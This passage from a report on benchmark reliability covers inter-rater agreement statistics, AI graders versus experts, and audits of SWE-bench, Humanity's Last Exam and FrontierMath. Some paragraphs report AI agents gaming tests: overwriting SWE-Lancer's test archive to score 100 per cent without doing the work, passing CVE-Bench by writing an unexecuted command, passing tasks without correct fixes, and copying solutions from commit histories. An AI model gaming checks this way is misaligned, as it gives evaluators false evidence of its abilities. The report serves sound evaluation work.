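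Kappa helps reveal the problem but doesn't solve it, because it can vary widely when one category is rare. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of health records, reports an item on which eight raters reached 97 per cent agreement with a kappa of 0.027. Kappa could not be calculated for five other items because all the raters gave identical answers.

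The evaluator of a lopsided dataset should therefore publish the counts as well as a coefficient, and report agreement on passes and on failures separately, as *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* plans to do for yes-or-no ratings of journal policies. The validation sample should also include extra responses that are likely to fail. Percent agreement and kappa from such a sample describe ordinary use only after the evaluator reweights the results to match the normal mix of responses.

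Some recent medical benchmarks, including *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), use macro-F1 for the same reason. With two graders and two categories, macro-F1 is the average of agreement on passes and agreement on failures. It is 0.72 in the left-hand column of the table and 0.90 in the right-hand column. Macro-F1 doesn't subtract chance agreement, so its values aren't directly comparable to kappa values.

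Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares the disagreement observed between marks for the same response, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if somebody shuffled all the marks among the responses, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha works with any number of graders, and each grader may mark only some of the responses. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two marks, so 6 against 7 can count as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 9. Alpha is almost the same as kappa in the table's examples, but the two differ more when one grader is stricter. Suppose two graders agree on 70 of 100 responses. If each passes 50, kappa and alpha are both 0.40. If one passes 65 and the other 35, alpha stays at 0.40 but kappa rises to 0.45, even though the graders now differ systematically.

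### Why a high correlation is not agreement

When graders give points, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is often more suitable. It treats the score that grader $j$ gives to response $i$ as the sum of an overall mean, the quality of the response, the strictness or leniency of the grader, and random error. If these last three have variances $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, two versions for a single grader's score are

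$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has a consistency version and an agreement version, and only the agreement version counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose an expert gives four plans 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of 10, and an automated grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, but the agreement ICC is 0.77. If a plan needs at least 5 points to count as feasible, the expert accepts two plans and the grader accepts three.

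Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different versions of the coefficient and comparing them, since a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that consistency may be enough for ranking, whereas selection by a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Likewise, a uniformly generous grader can still rank AI models correctly, but its scores can't support the claim that a model has passed a threshold.

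Patel and colleagues designed their blinded check to test whether automated grading "directionally correlates with human judgement". This is reasonable for comparing models, but it gives weaker support to absolute figures, such as the 88 per cent that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored with partial credit, or the 50 per cent of questions on which it met every criterion. The 50 per cent figure is particularly sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of satisfied criteria, and the errors are independent, a perfect answer to a question with eight criteria has only a 66 per cent chance of full marks.

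The ICC also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the graders are equally strict, the quality variance is 4, and the error variance is 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the same graders score a set of more similar responses, with a quality variance of 1, the ICC is 0.50. The ICC can therefore fall as models become more similar in quality, even if the graders remain just as accurate.

### When there is an outcome to check against

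Agreement statistics compare judgements with one another. Sometimes an evaluator can also compare the verdict from a dataset with what happened in use, such as whether a customer-service system made too many serious errors in its first three months. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of "unfit" verdicts among systems that went wrong in use, and *specificity* is the proportion of "fit" verdicts among those that did not.

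Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems go wrong, and the dataset has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It marks 240 systems as unfit, of which 160 do go wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 go wrong, the same dataset marks 114 as unfit, of which only 16 go wrong. To interpret an "unfit" verdict, a buyer therefore needs to know how common failure is, as well as the dataset's sensitivity and specificity.

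*Calibration* applies when the verdict is a probability. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of cases succeed among those given a 70 per cent chance of success. But an evaluator can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell good systems from bad ones, for instance by giving every system a 20 per cent chance of failure when 20 per cent of them fail. AISI meant its 10-point score to model the likelihood that a protocol would succeed if carried out. To test this, a laboratory would have to try protocols with different scores and count the successes. Pencharz and colleagues leave open whether performance on the written tasks is a good proxy for help in a laboratory.

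Sensitivity and specificity can also describe an automated grader if the evaluator treats the adjudicated marks as correct. Even when the grader's error rates are the same for every model, its errors affect the scores of strong and weak models differently. Suppose it passes 95 per cent of good answers but also 30 per cent of bad ones. A model whose answers are 40 per cent good scores 56 per cent, and one whose answers are 90 per cent good scores 88.5 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to about 33.

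### AI graders compared with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI built a grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians and a model judge whether medical answers meet individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements.

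| Source | Sample | Expert with expert | AI grader with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 tasks, less 12 that the grader could not reliably handle | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | Macro-F1 of 0.71 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, check on English data | 852 physician judgements from 52 HealthBench cases | Macro-F1 of 0.73 | Macro-F1 of 0.67 |

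GDPval's percentages count partial agreement as well as identical verdicts. A preference for the model's work scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human's work 0. Agreement is the average of $1-|H-A|$, where $H$ is the expert's score and $A$ the grader's, so a tie from one and a preference from the other count as half agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure because they consider kappa and alpha less directly applicable to ordered scores. This reason is weak, since alpha has a version for ordered scores.

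A rough correction for chance suggests that the omission matters. If 10 per cent of verdicts are ties and the rest divide evenly between human and model, chance alone would produce about 50 per cent agreement on this measure. After correction, the experts' 70.8 per cent becomes about 0.41, and the automated grader's 65.7 per cent becomes 0.31. The grader's 5-point shortfall is about a quarter of the experts' agreement above chance.

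Agreement was highest for the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but part of the effect could be chance. If experts prefer the human's work 85 per cent of the time, prefer the model's 10 per cent of the time and otherwise call a tie, chance agreement is 78 per cent.

OpenAI's GDPval grader also agreed less well with experts on work from capable OpenAI models. Models often favour their own responses, so a shared dataset shouldn't depend on one company's grader. When the grader and a tested model have the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* sensibly also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

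On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases, and 77 per cent of all their marks were passes. Two people who each passed 77 per cent of cases at random would agree about 65 per cent of the time, so the physicians' chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.37, and matching it is a modest achievement. In the check on English data in the last row of the table, graders were 5 or 6 points behind the physicians, so the match may depend on the sample and the grader.

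### Whether the usual cut-offs are justified

In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of research methods, found that most studies still interpret kappa with these labels. It also points out that Landis and Koch called the labels arbitrary and devised them for the example in their own paper.

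Mary McHugh later proposed stricter labels, under which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak" and only values of 0.80 or more are "strong". According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, she objected that calling 61 per cent agreement "substantial" could mislead a clinical laboratory, where it would mean an error rate of about 40 per cent. Her caution may be right, but this arithmetic treats kappa as the percentage of cases on which graders agree. If two graders each pass half of the responses, a kappa of 0.61 means they agree on about 80 per cent of them.

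The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's convention is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. He thought the minimum should depend on how much harm a mistaken conclusion would do, and these figures are a fallback for researchers who don't know that. Evaluators deciding whether to release a model usually know something about the harm a mistake would do.

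Physician agreement in JHealthBench-L had a kappa of 0.51. Landis and Koch call this "moderate", and McHugh calls it "weak". Krippendorff would discard data with an alpha that low.

No single cut-off can work for every dataset, because the coefficient depends on the mix of good and bad responses. Suppose two graders each recognise 95 per cent of good responses and 95 per cent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5 per cent of responses whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.81 if half of the responses are bad, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. The same graders would therefore pass Krippendorff's higher threshold in the first case and fail his lower one in the other two.

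The sample also has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. In the example of two graders who each pass 90 of 100 responses, a kappa of 0.44 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Criteria from the same response are not independent, so the real uncertainty may be greater. JHealthBench-L handles this by resampling whole cases when it compares graders.

A high universal minimum for agreement could also rule out whole subjects. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of only 0.28.

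Medical benchmarks have started to judge a grader by how well experts agree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts its automated grader if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the three reviewers' values, or if its 95 per cent confidence interval includes their mean. The second condition makes a poor grader easier to accept when the sample is small, because the interval is wider. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring the evaluator to set a margin in advance and show that the grader falls short of the comparison by no more than that margin, which is harder with less data. JHealthBench-L uses a non-inferiority rule to choose among graders, and reports the physicians' agreement as a reference line.

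But comparing a grader with experts only measures it relative to them, so a poor grader can match experts who agree poorly with each other. A better criterion would be whether the grader is accurate enough for the decision being made. An evaluator who wants to separate models three points apart needs to know that grading errors can't produce that difference, and can estimate this from the grader's sensitivity and specificity on each model's responses. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute introduced a statistical framework that assesses automated graders while also answering a study's main research question.

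### Shared errors and reasonable disagreement

All of these measures can show perfect agreement when graders share the same errors. Suppose two physicians and an AI grader rely on the same outdated treatment guideline, so they misjudge the same 20 of 100 responses in the same way and judge the rest correctly. Their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 80 per cent. Adding physicians with the same training would make the reference look more reliable without making it more accurate. Shared errors like these probably account for some of the mistakes that audits find in published items.

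Shared errors can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. If two physicians are each right 87 per cent of the time and err independently, they agree on about 77 per cent of responses. A perfect grader would agree with either of them on 87 per cent. A grader that agrees with them on 77 per cent is about as accurate as one physician if its errors are independent of theirs, but it could be less accurate if it has learned the same mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about a study in which a panel of language models had an ICC of 0.47, compared with 0.43 among clinicians. They think the panel was probably more consistent rather than a better judge.

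Agreement statistics can't detect errors that experts share. To help find them, experts can cite a dated source for each reference answer, and evaluators can recruit people trained in different traditions. Checking answers against a real outcome is the best option where one exists. Pencharz and colleagues would prefer rubrics based on a larger group of experts, which should reduce the effect of individual quirks but not of mistakes common to the whole field.

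Experts may also disagree without any of them being wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why HealthBench's physicians differed. Individual strictness had little to do with it, as the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variance in marks. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case or random. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

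Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases in which the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases with no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4 per cent, perhaps because they can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Dataset builders can therefore remove some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but not much, since these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variation.

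Dropping every item on which experts disagree would remove many borderline cases and make the dataset easier than the work it represents. A majority vote keeps these items but counts a model as wrong when it agrees with the minority. Borgohain and Mariathas prefer to keep all the experts' marks and report results separately for agreed and disputed cases. If six of ten experts accept a response, for instance, a grader that rejects it agrees with the other four, which is different from contradicting all ten.

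Telling real disagreement from error requires more marks per case than most datasets have. In HealthBench, 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every dispute is a tie between two physicians. No physician marked the same case twice, so a tie could be a real difference of opinion or a slip that the same physician wouldn't repeat. Slips may be common. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined slides they had classed as atypical gave the same diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

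## Audits of test items and rules for accepting or withdrawing them

Graders who all use the same wrong reference answer can still agree with one another, so finding such faults requires an audit of the items. Experts solve each item again or inspect it closely, compare their conclusions with the reference answer, and check whether the question is clear and whether the test of success passes correct work and fails incorrect work. Recent audits of four well-known benchmarks found faults in a large share of the items.

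### How an audit proceeds

Auditors first choose which items to examine. A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. Items that the best models fail usually contain more faults, because nearly every model fails an item whose reference answer is wrong, but the error rate among these items does not represent the whole dataset. Auditors with enough resources avoid this problem by checking every item.

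In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard benchmark covering many academic fields. Outside experts separately judged each item's question, final answer and rationale (the worked solution). Several frontier models also attempted each question eight times, which flagged items where the models' answers differed sharply from the reference answer. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 items unchanged.

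Two teams independently proposed corrections for each item that was faulty but looked repairable. Internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them, changing as little as possible so that the item still tested the same thing. This produced 1,143 revised items. The experts could not settle the other 689 items, which Zhai and colleagues released with labels giving the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

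One repaired item was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate depends on the ratio of two identical probabilities and is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong.

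Programming tasks need a different check because automated tests replace the reference answer. Auditors can find tests that are too strict, which reject correct programs, by reading the tests failed by programs that seem correct. Tests that are too lax accept incorrect programs, and the scores give no sign of the error.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes a way to look for lax tests, using 106 problems from the programming-contest site AtCoder. AI agents search for an input that makes a submitted program fail. The program then runs on that input three more times, and the failure counts only if the program gives the same wrong output or crashes every time. Reviewers of wrong answers see the problem and the input, but not the program or the expected output, so they can't simply confirm the agent's claim.

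### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before a developer addressed it. The model's change must pass tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, along with tests that check that nothing else broke. The model can't see any of these tests.

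OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how prone the tests were to rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if someone flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longest ones as possible.

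GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original dataset to 33.2 per cent on the new one. A larger share of easy tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many impossible tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. One task, for example, asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests also require a function called `get_annotation`, so a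 working solution that uses another function name fails. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. This is more than the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. The 59.4 per cent figure can't be extended to the other 362 tasks, because o3 usually passed them, so few can have tests that reject every reasonable solution.

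The other 362 tasks may have the opposite fault of accepting incorrect fixes, which an audit that starts from failures can't find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct fix. Correcting this would change 24 per cent of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

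OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

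To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to elicit them from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of the original fix or the task description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the probe shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

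### SWE-bench Pro and what "broken" means

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, where it had found much less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

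An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times with access to its code, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1 per cent).

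Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. It could also be lower, because reviewers who see only flagged tasks may come to expect faults. OpenAI asked the engineers to form a view before reading the filter's analysis. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have been a better safeguard, since it would also have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken.

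A broken task is not necessarily unsolvable. OpenAI gives the best pass rate as 80.3 per cent and calculates both figures on the same 731 public tasks, so they can be combined. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model with a score of 80.3 per cent passed about 587. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least

$$587 - 512 = 75$$

broken ones, about a third of the total. With the agents' count of 200 broken tasks the minimum is 56, and with the engineers' count of 249 it is 105.

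Some of these passes are easy to explain, because a task also counts as broken if its tests are lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as tests that are too strict or instructions that are vague or misleading. The agents' counts give a minimum of 26. In those cases, the model may have guessed the missing requirement from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

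Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so subtracting 30 points from the maximum doesn't give the correct maximum possible score, and a score of 80 per cent doesn't prove the audit wrong.

### Difficult questions and wrong answers

Each FrontierMath problem can take a researcher hours or days to solve, and other mathematicians had reviewed the problems before release. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later arranged second reviews of a random subsample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent of the original 350 in total.

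Bad luck in the earlier sample can't plausibly explain the difference. If 42 per cent of problems had errors, even a sample of 20 would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of containing at most one flawed problem. Unless the two reviews had very different ideas of what needed correcting, the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors. Any audit in which experts read a solution to a very hard problem and judge whether it looks right could miss errors in the same way.

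The builders of HLE relied on quick reviews too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later checked the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. According to Ríos's (2025) summary, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the rest depended on interpretation.

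HLE's builders, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, then did their own checks. They and other auditors found quite different error rates, partly because they counted different things.

| Check of HLE | Items | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by Ríos | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts the answer | About 30% |
| Phan and colleagues, the builders | Public set | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
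| The builders' second check | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| The same second check, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | Auditors changed the question or answer | About 26% |

The last figure is an inference from the scores published by Zhai and colleagues. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the items with a changed question or answer and 10 points overall. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about 26 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives the same result for most of the other models. The larger count of 1,143 revised items, 46 per cent of HLE, includes many in which only the rationale was wrong. Standard grading ignores the rationale, so these errors don't affect a model's score.

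HLE's selection rule probably made the errors more common. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the builders rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer correctly. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The rule removes those 760 questions and leaves 190 sound ones. It keeps all 50 faulty questions because the models' answers don't match the wrong references, so the error rate rises from 5 to 21 per cent.

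As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of the unsolved items in any dataset, because the models solve the sound items and leave the faulty ones.

Correcting HLE raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. Among the seven models in the published results, the order changed only for two tied models, whose scores moved slightly apart. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, also reports higher scores and broadly similar rankings. Faulty items seem to undermine claims about what a model can do more than claims about which model is best.

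### Rules for accepting an item

The simplest rule sets the number of reviewers and how their votes count. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave each of three reviewers a veto. Suppose each reviewer notices a real fault 60 per cent of the time, wrongly flags a sound task 10 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The veto rule would let through only 6 per cent of faulty tasks but discard 27 per cent of sound ones. A majority vote would let through 35 per cent of faulty tasks but discard just 3 per cent of sound ones.

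The quality of the original items also matters, because even a strict rule can't remove every faulty task from a poor collection. If 60 per cent of the original tasks were faulty, these three reviewers would discard 67 per cent of all tasks, close to OpenAI's actual figure, and about 12 per cent of the tasks they kept would still be faulty.

Other rules are checked by running code. A reference solution must pass the item's tests, and an unchanged or empty solution must fail them. SWE-bench applies both rules by requiring that some tests fail before the developer's fix and pass after it. Each organisation still has to repeat the check on its own computers because software versions may differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that were validated on its infrastructure.

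However, a reference solution is weak evidence that the tests are fair. The human developer's fix includes the function `get_annotation`, so it passes the tests that require it. A stronger rule would require a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the tests or the original fix.

A do-nothing solution can expose faults that a reference solution can't. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database unchanged. These requests make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing passes all of them. It beats an agent based on GPT-4o. Leaving the ticket alone is the right outcome, so the items are correct, but the test also needs to check that the agent looked up the rules or explained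 them to the customer.

Requiring experts to solve an item is a more demanding criterion. The developers who screened SWE-bench estimated how long each fix would take but did not have to write the fix. OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would not solve every task. A rule might accept an item only if two of three experts reach the reference answer without seeing it. That would catch nearly all wrong reference answers, because independent experts rarely make the same mistake by chance. But if each expert has a 20 per cent chance of solving a sound but very hard problem, the rule would keep only about 10 per cent of such problems. It would accept hardly any research-level mathematics problems, so builders have to depend on slower checks of the full solution for those.

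Zhu and colleagues collected many of these rules in their three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps with tools.

- *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Builders should verify the reference answers and the setup, provide an automatic solver that shows each task is possible, clear away leftover data between tasks, and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents failing easy tasks.
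- *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the task has succeeded. The checks depend on the method. Tests of code need human review and a measure of how much of the code they exercise, while text matching must cope with equivalent wording and with agents that list every possible answer.
- *Reporting* covers, among other things, open data and code, statistical uncertainty, comparison with baselines, and the likely effect of any faults that remain.

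Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the tests were in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. It could substitute a test that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing any work.

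The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for deciding whether to accept a benchmark. Each satisfied item earns one point and there is no pass mark, so SWE-Lancer loses no more for its open archive than it would for a missing confidence interval. Anyone using the checklist for acceptance should make some items compulsory, including that agents cannot access the answers and that an agent that does nothing fails. The checklist also sets no minimum for the number of reviewers or the expert solve rate.

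The list has led to repairs, though. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader checked whether a delay command appeared in the database log, but not whether it had run. An agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its query, which inflated results by 32.5 per cent. Builders can also use the list on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new set of research tasks and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

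### Versions, rescoring and withdrawal

A test item can become invalid after an evaluator has accepted it. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working because live websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Someone therefore has to maintain a shared dataset and give each corrected edition a version number.

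Scores from different versions of a dataset aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on the original HLE and 43 per cent on the corrected one. A reader comparing figures from an old report and a new one could mistake that 10-point difference for an improvement in the model.

How much work it takes to rescore old results depends on the correction. If a builder removes an item, anyone with item-level results can recalculate the score. If the builder corrects a reference answer, evaluators need the model's saved responses to grade them again. If the builder changes the question, someone must run the model again, which may be impossible once its developer has retired it. Epoch AI handled this well for FrontierMath by publishing a dated list of changes, keeping the first version available and running a selection of notable models on the second version.

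Reported scores also need a record of changes. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the post in which OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Early copies gave a hallucination rate (how often the model states false information) of 4.2 per cent. A copy made about two hours after the last of these gave 2 per cent, and the previous model's rate had fallen from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. Four other metrics had also changed. OpenAI said the changes were fixes that made the figures its best estimate of performance. They may well have been improvements, but a reader who had copied the first figures would not have known to replace them.

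Withdrawal is a last resort, and the cases so far don't suggest that a fixed error rate triggers it. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified when at least 16 per cent of its tasks were known to be faulty, and SWE-bench Pro when about 30 per cent were. Epoch AI kept FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems, probably because it is easier to repair. A mathematician can correct a problem's wording or answer, and most of the problems are private. Repairing SWE-bench Verified would mean rewriting many of the tests, and models would still have been trained on the published solutions.

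Saturation is another reason to withdraw a dataset. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that it moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to Pro as models approached the older benchmark's ceiling. That ceiling can be well below 100 per cent. A score of 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified leaves about 96 tasks unsolved, and OpenAI's audit found at least 82 faulty tasks. Models have solved some of the faulty tasks, so the unsolved and faulty tasks overlap only partly. But a benchmark can no longer measure much progress when the number of known faults is close to the number of remaining failures. Evaluators could adopt that comparison as their rule for withdrawal before they see the next model's score.

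Withdrawing a dataset also creates pressure to adopt another before anyone has checked it properly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February after testing it for contamination, but audited its tasks only later. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard had also moved to SWE-bench Pro.

### When developers audit tests on which they are ranked

OpenAI's models appear on the SWE-bench leaderboards, and Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models they scored on HLE-Verified. Such auditors have more reason to question items their own models fail than items those models pass. They could also favour corrections that match their models' answers, or abandon a benchmark when a rival starts to do well on it.

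The audit of SWE-bench Verified is open to the first criticism because OpenAI chose the tasks from o3's failures. The faults may still be real. Anyone can read the test that requires `get_annotation` and confirm that the task description doesn't mention it. OpenAI also reported unflattering findings, including contamination in its own model as well as in its competitors', and retracted its own advice after five months. The audit of SWE-bench Pro also looked for lax tests, which inflate scores.

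HLE-Verified's published scores can be used to check whether its corrections favoured Alibaba's models. If they did, those models should have gained more than the others on the corrected items. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 34 points, in the middle of a range from 30 to 40, and a DeepSeek model gained the most. This suggests the corrections did not favour Alibaba, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards AI models in general, since several models helped to check the items. After correction, GPT-5.2 answered 52 per cent of the revised items correctly and only about 40 per cent of the rest. HLE's selection rule could explain this gap, because an easy question could pass it only if the recorded answer was wrong, so the revised items may be easier than the rest. But the auditors may also have been more willing to accept corrections that the models agreed with.

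An auditor with no model in the ranking can still depend on a developer that has one. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it.

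Developers should take part in audits because they can run a model 64 times on every task, and their records of failed attempts are some of the best evidence of a faulty test. They should be able to nominate suspicious items, while an outside body adds a random sample of items that models pass, hides from reviewers which items were nominated, and makes the final decision. Publishing the individual judgements also helps. OpenAI released all of its 2024 annotations for SWE-bench, so anyone who thinks it was too strict to reject an item on one reviewer's objection can apply a majority vote and build a different dataset from the same reviews.

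## Patterns in the scores of many models

A dataset with no faulty items may still measure something other than what its builders intended. Evaluators can check for this by running many models on many datasets and studying how the scores vary together. Datasets that measure the same construct should rank the models in much the same order (*convergent validity*), and datasets that measure different constructs should rank them less similarly (*discriminant validity*). Evaluators can also check whether a dataset predicts anything that a model's general capability doesn't (*incremental validity*).

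### How precise one score is

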